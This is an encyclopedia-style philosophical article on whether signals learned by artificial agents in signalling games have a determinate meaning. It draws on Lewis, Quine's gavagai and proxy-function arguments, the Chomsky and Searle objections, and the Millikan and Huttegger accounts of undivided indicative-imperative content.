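# Do signals that artificial agents learn to use have a determinate meaning?

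## Signalling games and how several readings can fit the same behaviour

Artificial agents that are rewarded for coordinating, and that have a channel to coordinate through, often come to use signals that nobody designed. Computer scientists call the result emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, defines it as communication that develops among artificial agents through interaction, without anyone programming it in beforehand. A more cautious name is emergent code, meaning the signals, and the rules for using them, that agents learn. To say what the signals mean, an observer needs a reading, which is an assignment of meanings to the signals. Often several readings fit everything the agents do, and philosophers disagree about whether one of them has to be correct.

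The problem predates artificial agents. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defended the common view that words mean what they do by convention. W. V. Quine had objected that conventions are agreements, and that people could not have made the first agreement about language without already having a language. Lewis replied that a convention can start without an agreement. On his account, a convention is roughly a regularity that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. For example, the telephone system in his home town in Ohio once cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still, arguably, the received view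 in philosophy. Lewis applied this account to meaning using a simple game.

### The game with two states

A signalling game has two players. The sender sees a state of the world but can only send a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act suits the state.

The smallest interesting signalling game has two states, two signals and two acts. In one example, a lamp is red or green with equal probability. The sender can send A or B, and the receiver can press a left or a right button. Each player earns 1 if the receiver presses left when the lamp is red or right when it is green, and nothing otherwise.

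A sender's rule fixes a signal for each state, and a receiver's rule fixes an act for each signal. With two options for each of two inputs, there are four possible rules on each side and sixteen ways to pair them. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, works out the average reward for every pairing. Here are his results, with the lamp and the buttons in place of his abstract states and acts:

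| Sender's rule | A → left, B → right | A → right, B → left | always left | always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red → A, green → B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| red → B, green → A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A pair of rules that earns the full reward in every state is called a signalling system, and this game has exactly two. If the sender uses the same signal for both colours, the receiver can't tell them apart, so it does the same thing either way and is right half the time. The sender must therefore use a different signal for each colour, which it can do in two ways. For each way, only one receiver's rule matches each colour with its button. By the same argument, a game with *n* states, *n* signals and *n* acts has *n*! signalling systems.

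The two systems are also the only pairings in which each player would lose by changing its rule alone, so a pair that reaches one of them tends to stay there. The four pairings at the bottom right, where the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always presses the same button, are stable in a weaker sense. Neither player would gain by changing alone, so a pair can remain there without communicating.

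Nothing in the game favours one signalling system over the other. Signal A could just as well have gone with green, much as "big" could have meant "small", to use the example from Quine's foreword to Lewis's book. Everyone in the debate accepts this arbitrariness. They disagree about what A means once a pair has settled on one of the systems.

### Learning a code from nothing

Lewis's players are rational, know each other to be rational, and reach a signalling system by reasoning their way to one that stands out. For instance, someone might warn strangers about quicksand by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger objects that in the symmetrical game no signalling system stands out. Even the scarecrow works only for people who already see it as a stand-in for themselves, which is part of the understanding Lewis set out to explain.

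The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1996 that signalling can evolve among players with little or no rationality. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, list four processes that can stabilise signalling, from least to most thought required: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of whoever is successful, and rational choice. Lewis assumed that his players had beliefs and intentions, which an observer could use to decide what a signal meant, but simple learners may have neither.

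*Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, analyses a very simple kind of learner. The sender has an urn for each colour of the lamp, holding balls marked A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, holding balls marked left and right. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round the sender draws a ball from the urn for the colour it sees and sends the signal marked on the ball. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and presses the button marked on it. Each player puts its ball back, and adds another of the same kind only if the round was a success.

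Suppose the first three rounds go like this:

| | Sender's red urn (A, B) | Sender's green urn (A, B) | Receiver's A urn (left, right) | Receiver's B urn (left, right) | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| Round 1: red, A, left (success) | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 37/72 |
| Round 2: green, A, left (failure) | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 37/72 |
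| Round 3: green, B, right (success) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 5/9 |

The first success is luck, but it changes the odds for the next round. If the lamp is now red, the players can succeed with A and left (2/3 × 2/3) or with B and left (1/3 × 1/2), for a total chance of 11/18. If it is green, they can succeed with A and right (1/2 × 1/3) or with B and right (1/2 × 1/2), for a total of 5/12. The average of the two is 37/72, or about 0.51. Success on green has become less likely than before, and three fifths of the successes there will now use B, so the chance success with red and A makes green more likely to pair with B. In round 3 the players succeed with green and B, which brings the overall chance of success to 5/9.

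Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100 percent and the pair approaches one of the two signalling systems, each with probability 1/2. Their proof covers two equally likely states, and learning can fail in other cases. Barrett found that urn learning failed in about 10 percent of runs with three states and three signals, 22 percent with four of each and 59 percent with eight of each. When the two states are not equally likely, the players sometimes end up ignoring the signals altogether, as Skyrms shows for evolving populations in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. The successful runs are enough for the question of meaning, because they show that two players that start with no code and no thoughts about each other can end up with a perfect code.

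Neural networks can learn a code in much the same way, from far messier inputs. The sender is a network that takes the pixel values of an image and outputs a probability for each signal. The receiver is another network that takes the signal, often along with some images, and outputs a probability for each act. Each network draws its choice according to those probabilities. Where the urn learner would add a ball, the training algorithm adjusts the weights inside both networks so that rewarded choices become a little more probable in similar circumstances. The urn learner keeps its states in separate urns, so adding a ball for red leaves the green urn unchanged. A network, however, runs every image through the same weights, so an adjustment made on one photograph changes its response to all the others, including ones it has never received. Which photographs it ends up treating alike depends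 on features that nobody chose in advance and that training happened to make useful.

Researchers usually train such agents on one of two tasks. In a discrimination task, the receiver gets the signal together with several candidates and must pick out the one the sender saw. Peters and colleagues describe Lewis's game to computer scientists in this form. With four candidates, a receiver that ignored the signal would be right a quarter of the time. In a reconstruction task, the receiver gets no candidates and must reproduce the sender's item from the signal alone, for example by redrawing an image or listing an object's shape, colour and position. Its score depends on how close it comes, which might be measured by the share of attributes it gets right or the average squared difference between the pixels of the two images.

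### Four kinds of rival reading

Even when a pair of trained agents uses the signal A without error, observers who share a complete record of play can disagree in at least four ways about what A means. The scene the agents look at varies below, but the signal is always A.

In the lamp game, signal A could be a statement or an instruction. The sender sends A only when the lamp is red, and the receiver always presses left when it gets A, so "the light is red" and "press left" fit their behaviour equally well. Lewis thought the difference depended on which player has more discretion, but here both follow fixed rules. The same doubt applies to familiar codes, such as the one in the story of Paul Revere, where a lookout in a Boston church tower was to hang one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. Planer and Godfrey-Smith find it natural to say that one lantern means that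 the British are coming by land, and add in a footnote that they are setting aside any imperative content it might have.

Suppose the agents are trained on a discrimination task with photographs, and every photograph of a dog in the training set, and no other, happens to have a bright patch at upper left. The sender sends A for exactly those photographs. One observer reads A as "a dog" and another reads it as "a bright patch at upper left", and the agents' behaviour fits both readings. The two properties always occurred together in training, but a photograph of a dog at night would show a dog without the bright patch.

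Some readings differ in meaning but apply in exactly the same situations. Such readings are called coextensive. Suppose signal A goes with photographs of rabbits. It could mean "a rabbit" or, to use Quine's example, "an undetached part of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, and the reverse, so no photograph could show one without the other.

All of these observers assume that A means the same thing to both agents, but it may not. In the example with the dogs, the sender might be responding to dogs while the receiver looks for bright patches, and they would never fail on the training photographs. The same can happen in the lamp game if two agents take turns. The first agent could send A for red and B for green but, when receiving, press right on A and left on B, while the second agent does the opposite in both roles. The pair then follows one of the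 two signalling systems when the first agent sends and the other when the second sends. Every round earns the full reward, although each agent uses A for one colour when it sends and acts on A as if it went with the other colour when it receives. Success therefore does not guarantee that the agents share a meaning, although *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) states a common view that these games show how arbitrary signals can acquire conventional meanings "shared between the different players".

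### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

The meaning of a signal is underdetermined when the evidence so far fits several readings, though more evidence might show which is correct. It is indeterminate when no fact makes one of those readings the correct one, so more evidence could not settle the question.

The choice between the dog reading and the bright-patch reading looks like a plain case of underdetermination. Someone can show the sender a dog at night and see whether it sends A. The result might also rule out both readings, if the sender turned out to need the dog and the patch together. If the researchers have deleted the agents, nobody can run the test any more, but that is only bad luck, because there was still something to find out.

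No photograph can separate rabbits from rabbit parts, so the agents' responses to photographs will never decide which of the two a signal means. Other facts might decide it, such as what acting on the signal was good for, how the signal combines with others, or what goes on inside the agents. The meaning is indeterminate only if both readings fit all such facts equally well, and showing that they do requires a separate argument.

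Even when readings differ, it can be hard to decide between them. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a sensory system that, as the sender, cannot tell nutritious flies from harmless flying specks and sends the same signal for both. The signal carries the information "fly or speck", but acting on it succeeds only when there is a fly. An observer can know all this and still not know whether the signal means "fly or speck" or just "fly", and observing more cases would not help. Planer and Godfrey-Smith think it is a mistake to look for a single answer here.

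Ambiguity and vagueness both differ from having several coextensive readings. The word "bank" is ambiguous because it has two correct meanings, and the context usually shows which one a speaker means. An emergent code could also contain an ambiguous signal, if a sender used A for red lamps in one room and for open doors in another. Vagueness concerns the edges of a meaning. As a lamp fades from red through orange to yellow, there may be no fact about where "red" stops applying, though the bright red lamp at the start is a clear case. Coextensive readings differ even in the clear cases. If it is unclear whether a half-hidden animal is a rabbit, it is just as unclear whether an undetached part of a rabbit is there, so sharpening the boundary would not help us choose between the two readings.

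If an observer knew everything about how a pair of artificial agents had learned a signal and how they use it, would one of the readings that fit those facts be the correct one? If not, is that true of every language, including human languages, or only of very simple signalling systems?

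## The view that no fact settles what a signal means

Quine thought that at least the individual words in a sentence have no determinate meaning, and that this is as true of human languages as of any other code. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968) he attacked the common picture of language as a museum, in which the meanings are the exhibits and the words are their labels. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) calls this a key metaphor in his thinking about language. If the picture were right, an interpretation would be correct when it matched each word to its meaning. Quine wanted to study meaning empirically, like the rest of nature. He thought such a study could find only what speakers are disposed to say and accept in which circumstances, and two interpretations can fit all of those dispositions and still differ on what a word means.

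### The linguist and the rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who has to learn the language of a previously uncontacted people without an interpreter or a related language. He calls this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different scenes and see whether the speaker agrees. Listening for more remarks is a poor test because people make one remark at a time. Suppose that three of the local sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The linguist would never hear two of them on the same occasion, so nothing would show that a speaker who said "Rabbit" would also have accepted "Animal". Before asking questions, the linguist must work out which sounds mean yes and no. Quine suggests repeating people's own remarks back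 to them, since they will mostly agree with what they have just said.

Quine then defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence for one speaker at one time. Its affirmative half contains every stimulation that would prompt the speaker to say yes to the sentence, and its negative half contains every stimulation that would prompt a no. A stimulation prompts a yes if the speaker would say no after some other stimulation, and this one, coming next, would change the answer to yes. Quine adds this condition because a speaker might accept a sentence like "someone is away tracking a giraffe" all day, regardless of what is in view. He treats the stimulations as patterns of light at the eye, not as the rabbits themselves, because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

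Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will not match perfectly. A local fly might hover around rabbits, so that locals who see the fly near a vague movement in the grass say yes to "Gavagai", while the linguist would not say yes to "Rabbit". Quine thinks the linguist should accept a few such mismatches and translate by the closest fit.

Researchers can find something close to a stimulus meaning for an artificial sender by showing it images. If the network has no memory, the previous image doesn't affect its response, so the affirmative half of signal A's stimulus meaning is the set of images for which the network sends A. However, the sender chooses between signals rather than answering yes or no to each one. A sender with one signal for animals and another for rabbits might always use the second for a rabbit, even though the first would also be true. Researchers can also test the receiver by giving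 it the animal signal along with a rabbit and three stones. If it picks the rabbit, it accepts the signal for rabbits too.

### Cutting the sentence into words

So far the linguist has only translated a whole sentence. Quine writes "Gavagai" with a capital for the sentence and "gavagai" without one for the word. The word might be true of rabbits, of undetached rabbit parts, or of rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. It might also name a single thing, such as the scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. On any of these readings, speakers would say yes to "Gavagai?" in the same scenes. Pointing does not settle which reading is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of it.

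Asking about identity would not settle whether "gavagai" means rabbit or rabbit stage, because the linguist must first decide which local expression means "is the same as". Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit in the morning and to the same rabbit in the afternoon, asks "Is this the same gavagai as that?" and gets a yes. If the linguist has translated the expression correctly, the answer seems to show that gavagais are rabbits, since the morning and afternoon stages are different stages. But the expression might instead mean "is a stage of the same animal as", in which case we would also expect a yes if gavagais are rabbit stages.

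Quine called such decisions analytical hypotheses. They are the linguist's proposals about how to divide sentences into words and which English words and constructions match the pieces. The linguist can only judge them as a set, because a change to one can make up for a change to another. Quine concluded that several sets would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that none would be the correct one. Gareth Evans later objected that the ways words combine narrow the choice more than Quine allowed.

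"Ontological Relativity" gives an example from Japanese, in which "five oxen" can be expressed with three words: a numeral, a classifier for animals, and a word for oxen. A linguist could group the classifier with the numeral, as a special form of "five" for counting animals, and take the last word to be true of each individual ox. Or the linguist could take the last word to work like the English word "cattle" and group the classifier with it to mean "head of cattle". The noun refers to different things on the two accounts, but the whole phrase translates as "five oxen" on both.

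Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, uses the Japanese example to separate two claims that readers had conflated. The inscrutability of reference, which he also calls the inscrutability of terms, means that an observer can reassign what the parts of a sentence refer to without changing when speakers accept the whole sentence. The indeterminacy of translation concerns whole sentences. The example supports only the inscrutability of reference.

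### Moving every referent one place round

A small code shows how this reassignment works. Suppose a sender watches three lamps, a, b and c, and reports on them with messages made of a name (n1, n2 or n3) and a predicate, P. On the obvious reading, n1 refers to lamp a, n2 to lamp b and n3 to lamp c, and P means "is on". Lamps a and b are currently on, and lamp c is off.

If we shift every referent one place, from a to b, b to c and c to a, then the name n1 refers to b, n2 to c and n3 to a. The things that P is true of must shift too, so P is true of b and c instead of a and b.

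| | Obvious reading | Rotated reading |
|---|---|---|
| n1, n2, n3 refer to | a, b, c | b, c, a |
| P is true of | a, b | b, c |
| P n1 | true, because P is true of a | true, because P is true of b |
| P n2 | true, because P is true of b | true, because P is true of c |
| P n3 | false, because P is not true of c | false, because P is not true of a |

Every message keeps its truth value. If the code also had words for "not" and "and", messages built with them would keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of the shorter messages they contain. "At least two things are P" would also stay true, since P is true of two lamps on each reading.

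The same thing happens with any number of objects. If f(x) is the object that replaces x, then a name that referred to x now refers to f(x), and P is now true of f(y) for every y it was true of before. The function f never maps two objects to the same one, so P is true of f(x) on the new reading exactly when it was true of x on the old one. Three named lamps allow six arrangements of the referents, counting the original, and *n* named objects allow *n*!.

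An observer can't expose the rotated reading by waiting for the lamps to change, because on that reading P can mean "comes just after a lamp that is on", where b comes after a, c after b, and a after c. Waiting would work if P simply meant "is b or c". On the obvious reading, P n1 means that lamp a is on. On the rotated reading, it means that lamp b comes just after a lamp that is on, which is true exactly when a is on. The two readings therefore agree in all eight combinations of lamps on and off, so an observer can't tell them apart from the sender's behaviour.

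Quine called a rule like f a proxy function because it gives each object another object as its proxy. The proxy for each rabbit could be the whole universe apart from that rabbit, as long as every predicate that was true of the rabbit is reinterpreted to be true of its proxy. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam used the same technique in a version of his model-theoretic argument. He showed how to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Putnam was attacking the idea that words could be tied to a mind-independent world in just one way. Quine concluded that it only makes sense to ask what a word refers to relative to some scheme of translation.

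The truth of whole sentences doesn't fix what their parts refer to. This mathematical result is undisputed, so someone who thinks that n1 really refers to lamp a has to appeal to something else, such as what causes the sender to use n1, or how much more natural the obvious reading is. Quine would accept that these are good reasons for an observer to prefer the obvious reading, but would deny that they make it the correct one.

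### A signal with no parts

Quine thought the linguist could establish more than the famous gavagai example suggests. He held that a linguist can translate observation sentences, such as "Red" or "Rabbit", which people accept or reject according to what is in front of them, with little variation between speakers. The only risk of error is the ordinary one of generalising from a sample. The linguist can also identify some logical words. For example, a word for "not" turns short sentences that a speaker accepts into ones the speaker rejects, and vice versa.

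A signal with no separate parts is like Quine's sentence "Gavagai" before a translator divides it into words. If agents use signal A for photographs of rabbits, then by Quine's standard "there is a rabbit" and "there is an undetached part of a rabbit" are both correct translations of it, because English speakers would accept the two sentences in exactly the same scenes. The translations seem to conflict because we hear the separate words "rabbit" and "part" in them, but A has no parts for those words to match. Similarly, someone can translate the whole phrase "for the sake of" into a language that has nothing corresponding to "sake".

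On Quine's view, the inscrutability of reference does not affect an unsegmented signal, because none of its parts refers to anything. The problem begins when an observer divides a message into names and predicates, as with the three lamps. It is surprising that a language with words should have a problem that a lone signal lacks. A critic could reply that the two English sentences plainly differ in meaning, and that Quine has only refused to ask which of them A matches. Quine would answer that the difference comes from how English sentences break down into words, and that A has no corresponding structure.

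Quine's method can also settle two of the other disagreements about signal A. The dog reading and the bright-patch reading have different stimulus meanings, so the linguist can tell them apart. Stimulus meaning is defined for each speaker, so a linguist who studied each agent separately would notice if the two used A for different colours. The linguist cannot use the method to decide whether A is a statement or an instruction, because Quine starts from sentences that people can accept or reject, and so assumes that the sentences are statements.

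In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) compares engineers who try to interpret neural networks to Quine's linguist. These networks learn labels from people rather than inventing their own code. In one example, every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow, and the network learned to label snowy landscapes as wolves. Demichelis treats this as a case of the inscrutability of reference. By Quine's definitions it isn't one, because a photograph of an empty snowy field can show whether the network is responding to wolves or to snow. The engineers are like the linguist at an early stage, when asking more questions still helps. A closer parallel would be the choice between wolves and undetached wolf parts.

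### Whole sentences and Chomsky's objection

In his 1970 paper, Quine complained that readers had taken the gavagai example for the basis of his doctrine and hoped to refute it by solving the example. His claim about whole sentences is stronger than the inscrutability of reference. Two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers of a language are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into two English sentences that nobody would call equivalent. One of these English sentences might even be true and the other false.

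His argument for this starts by supposing that two physical theories, A and B, contradict each other but fit all possible observations equally well, including observations that nobody will ever make. A linguist translating a foreign physicist's work can match the physicist's observation sentences with English ones, but has to translate the theoretical sentences using analytical hypotheses, which are tested mainly by whether the implied observation sentences match up. Because A and B imply the same observations, it may be possible to translate the physicist as believing either theory, with about the same amount of awkward paraphrase. Neither new experiments nor questions to the physicist would settle the choice, because both theories would fit the results and the linguist could interpret the answers in both ways.

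The amount of indeterminacy depends on how often theories tie in this way. Quine admitted that readers who expect ties only in the most speculative physics need to accept indeterminacy only in the translation of that physics. He himself thought the indeterminacy extended to ordinary talk about ordinary objects.

This argument barely applies to the codes of the last section. A sender that reports on a lamp or a photograph has no theory that goes beyond what it observes, so an observer has no A and B to choose between. The argument could matter more if agents began to signal about things that neither sender nor receiver could observe.

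Noam Chomsky objected, in "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" (1968), that Quine had found nothing special about translation. In every science, hypotheses go beyond the evidence, and several can fit whatever evidence we have. Physicists do not conclude from this that there is no fact about what they study, so linguists have no reason to either. *Word and Object* is open to this objection because, as *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) points out, Quine's thesis has two parts. The first is that conflicting translations can fit all the observable data (underdetermination, in the terms of the last section), and the second is that no fact makes one of them correct (indeterminacy). Chomsky thought Quine had shown only the first, and he could grant it while denying that the second follows.

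Quine answered that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the underdetermination of physics. Suppose we accept theory A. As far as we are concerned, that settles every question about physics, including questions about the foreign physicist's body and brain, yet we can still translate the physicist as believing A or as believing B. Quine thought that our choice of theory was a claim about the world that could be true or false, but that no fact remained to make our choice of translation true or false.

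This answer is weakest where it assumes that facts about the brain would leave the choice open. Quine thought it misleading to compare a speaker to a black box with the answer hidden inside, and he doubted that every distinction we draw in ordinary talk about beliefs has its own physical mechanism. His doubt is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the distinction between believing A and believing B has no such mechanism. In *Word and Object* he had allowed that a bilingual person might have a private scheme of translation in the nerves, but he argued that a second bilingual could have a different scheme and still use both languages in exactly the same way. Chomsky could reply that the two people would differ in what they mean. Quine would not count this as a difference in meaning, because it doesn't affect how they use either language.

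Many critics have therefore thought that the conclusion depends on Quine's behaviourism, the assumption that only publicly observable behaviour, and dispositions to it, can fix what words mean. Yoes reports the common complaint that the thesis is hardly surprising once we assume behaviourism. He also sets out a sharper version, that it is odd for Quine to defend scientists' use of theoretical terms they cannot define by observation but refuse the same treatment to "meaning". The complaint matters for artificial agents because two networks can send the same signal for every image while working quite differently inside.

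It is also unclear how often translators would face such a choice. Quine never produced two rival manuals for an actual language, and he explained that this would mean doing the entire work of translation a second time. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees in an interesting sense, and thinks the degree is probably not very high. The code for the three lamps is small enough that we could write out both manuals in full, but they disagree only about the parts of each message, not about when the whole message is true.

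### Searle's objection and the home language

Quine thought the problem also arises between speakers of the same language. When an English speaker hears a neighbour say "rabbit", it is easiest to assume that the neighbour means what the listener would mean by the word. But a perverse and ingenious listener could use a different scheme, in which the neighbour is talking about rabbit stages, and make it fit everything the neighbour is disposed to say.

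John Searle argued, in "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987), that Quine's conclusion refutes the assumptions he started from. If no fact settles what my neighbour means by "rabbit", then no fact settles what I mean by it either. But I know that when I say "rabbit" I mean a rabbit and not a rabbit stage. Searle added that we could not understand Quine's thesis if it were true, because to follow the gavagai example, readers must already grasp that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" differ in meaning in their own language.

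Quine had given his answer almost twenty years earlier, in "Ontological Relativity". He compared reference to position. We can say where something is only relative to a frame of reference, and what a word refers to only relative to a background language. We could then ask what the words of the background language refer to, and so on without end, but in practice we stop at our own language and take its words at face value. In English, "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and rabbits are different from rabbit stages. We can say both without a scheme of translation, and Quine never denied either. He denied that there is a further fact, independent of every language, about what "rabbit" refers to.

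Searle rejected this answer. He argued that if the choice of a scheme is arbitrary, making that choice cannot supply the difference between meaning rabbits and meaning rabbit stages, and that a speaker knows the difference before choosing anything. Searle counts what speakers know about their own meanings as evidence, while Quine counts only what others could observe.

Searle's argument does not apply to the urn learners in the last section, because they have no knowledge of their own meanings that could contradict an observer's rotated reading. An observer cannot take their code at face value either, because it is nobody's home language and any statement of what it means is a translation. So even if Searle is right about human speakers, Quine could still be right about very simple agents whose messages have parts. In that case, reference would be inscrutable in their codes but not in human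 languages.

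## The view that simple signals have an undivided content

Quine's method cannot show whether signal A in the lamp game means "the light is red" or "press left". Some philosophers think there is nothing to find out, because A is too simple to be either a statement or an instruction. In their view, both translations fit because A has an undivided content, which both tracks a state and prompts an act. They think translating A into English forces a choice that has no basis in the signal.

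Lewis came close to this view in *Convention*. Franke explains in *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* that Lewis gave every signal in a signalling system two meanings. Its indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. If a pair has settled on the system that links A with red, A's indicative meaning is that the lamp is red and its imperative meaning is to press left. Lewis noticed that he had described such a case without mentioning meaning, yet "nothing important seems to have been left unsaid". He inferred that the facts he had described must already give the signals their meanings.

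Lewis also described when a signal has one of the two meanings rather than the other. It is a statement if only the receiver has to think about what to do, and an instruction if only the sender does. A patient usually wants a doctor to say which pills to take, because the patient could do little with the diagnosis. Someone choosing between two jobs usually wants facts about them, not orders. In the lamp game neither player has to think, so A is neutral between the two.

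Franke points out limits of Lewis's definition. Lewis supported it by showing that people in a signalling system satisfy Paul Grice's account of meaning, on which a speaker means something by intending to affect an audience through its recognition of that intention. Nobody can sensibly ascribe such reasoning to flowers, neurons or urn learners.

The definition also includes in a signal's meaning every state in which a sender uses it, even to deceive the receiver. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. On Lewis's definition, the flash means that there is either a *Photinus* female ready to mate or a *Photuris* female ready to eat. Franke models this with a game in which the honest state is twice as likely as the deceptive one, so receivers still do best to respond to the signal and the deception can last. He suggests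 that a signal should mean only those states that help explain why receivers came to respond to it. This problem doesn't arise in the lamp game, because its players always want the same thing.

### Tracking and prompting at once

Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) describes William Harms's theory of meaning, which is built around signals of this simple kind. A signal has what Harms calls primitive content if it both tracks the environment and motivates behaviour. One convention fixes which state makes the signal true, and another fixes which behaviour is the proper response. Huttegger says such a signal refers to a pair of a state and an act. For signal A, the pair is the red lamp and pressing left.

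Harms thought that signals with primitive content could not be translated into human languages. Philosophers of language usually explain a sentence as a proposition, with a subject and a predicate, expressed in some mood. "The door is open" and "Open the door" are both about the door being open, but the first is indicative and the second is imperative. Signal A has no parts, so a translator has to add a subject, a predicate and a mood. "The light is red" and "press left" look like competing translations only after these have been added.

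Ruth Millikan developed a similar idea in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), which begins with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries could be a shopping list or an inventory. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag, but if an inventory doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Millikan calls the first kind of representation directive and the second descriptive. She argues that some representations are both at once, and names them after the pushmi-pullyu, the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

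One of Millikan's examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call has a directive content, roughly "come here and eat", because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It also has a descriptive content, roughly "there is food here", because coming benefits the chicks only if there is food. Millikan assumes that the chicks go straight to the calling hen, without forming a belief that there is food, combining it with a desire to eat, and concluding that they should go.

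Millikan denies that the call is a description ("there is food here") joined to an instruction ("come and eat"). An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure instruction only by combining it with information about the world. Both take practical reasoning, so she thinks that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than either. If the chicks could use the description separately, they might remember where the food was and come back the next day. The receiver in the lamp game is even more limited than a chick. It has learned which button to press when it gets A, and it can do nothing else with the information that the lamp is red.

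Millikan also finds pushmi-pullyu representations in human language. When a parent tells a child "we don't eat peas with our fingers", the sentence describes what people do and also directs the child to do the same. English uses the ordinary declarative form for such sentences, which Millikan thinks may explain why people overlook them. If she is right, undivided content is not confined to very simple codes, although English also has sentences that only describe or only direct.

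Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that this account fits badly with the core of teleosemantics, the theory that derives the content of a representation from its function. He argues that the two together imply that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu, which undermines one of the main reasons for introducing the idea. Undivided content would then no longer be a mark of simplicity. A defender could give up teleosemantics and keep the contrast, because how chicks get from hearing a call to acting on it doesn't depend on which theory of content is right.

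### Games in which statements and instructions separate

If A's content is undivided because the lamp game is so simple, a more complex game might divide it. Huttegger adds a choice about whether to deliberate. By this he means processing information before signalling or acting, which even a cell could do.

One of Huttegger's examples is the California ground squirrel, which seems to have one alarm call for birds of prey and another for ground predators. But the squirrels sometimes use the bird call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a bird that is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the bird call is an instruction for emergencies and the ground call is a statement about a slower threat.

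Suppose a predator is equally likely to be near or far. If it is near, the sender should deliberate to make sure it really is a predator, and the receiver should hide as soon as it gets the signal. If it is far, the sender should signal without deliberating, and the receiver should deliberate before responding. Both players earn 1 if the receiver does the right thing and the right player has deliberated, and 0 otherwise. Each player now has sixteen possible rules instead of four.

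In 54 pairings of these rules, neither player would gain by changing its rule alone. Each player would lose by doing so in only two of the 54. In one, the sender deliberates and sends A when the predator is near, and the receiver hides at once. When the predator is far away, the sender sends B without deliberating, and the receiver deliberates. The other pairing swaps A and B. By Lewis's test, the signal for a near predator is an instruction and the signal for a far one is a statement. In Huttegger's simulations, the evolving populations always reached one of these two pairings, each about half the time.

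Huttegger then relaxes the rules so that the players earn half the reward if the receiver does the right thing but the wrong player has deliberated. The two outcomes above are still the best, and each occurred in about 40 percent of simulations. In the rest, one player always deliberated and the other never did, for an average reward of 3/4. If the sender does all the deliberating, both signals are instructions, and if the receiver does, both are statements. The distinction matters less as this partial reward approaches the full one. If deliberating makes no difference to the reward, the game is the same as the lamp game, where Huttegger thinks the distinction has no meaning.

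Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports two objections to this model. Kevin Zollman objected that in its best outcomes each signal still goes with exactly one state and exactly one act, whereas a statement should leave the act open and an instruction should leave the state open. An observer who recorded only states, signals and acts could not tell this game from the lamp game. Franke's *On Assertoric and Directive Signals and the Evolution of Dynamic Meaning* (2012) argues that models should use the criteria linguists use to distinguish types of clause, and linguists don't identify an imperative by checking whether the speaker deliberated. Chen notes that this second objection has less force for animal signals, which Huttegger also wanted to explain.

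Zollman's own model, from "Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games" (2011), adds a second receiver. In terms of the lamp game, the two receivers must press different buttons. When the lamp is red, the first should press left and the second right, and when it is green they should do the opposite. Everyone earns 1 if both receivers get it right, and nothing otherwise. The sender can send the receivers the same signal or different ones, and either method can earn the full reward:

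| | Lamp | First receiver | Second receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same signal to both | red | gets A, presses left | gets A, presses right |
| | green | gets B, presses right | gets B, presses left |
| Different signals | red | gets A, presses left | gets B, presses right |
| | green | gets B, presses right | gets A, presses left |

Zollman counts A as a statement when the sender uses the same signal for both receivers. A then shows that the lamp is red, but not which button a receiver will press, since one presses left and the other right. Zollman counts A as an instruction when the sender sends each receiver a different signal. Whoever gets A then presses left, but someone gets A in every round, whatever the colour of the lamp.

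In Huttegger's first game the rewards determine which signal is the instruction, but in Zollman's game they do not. To earn the full reward, each receiver must respond differently to A and B, which it can do in two ways. The signals are instructions if both receivers follow the same rule and statements if they follow opposite rules. The first receiver does the same thing in both halves of the table, so an observer who watched only that receiver would see the ordinary lamp game and could not tell whether the signals were instructions or statements.

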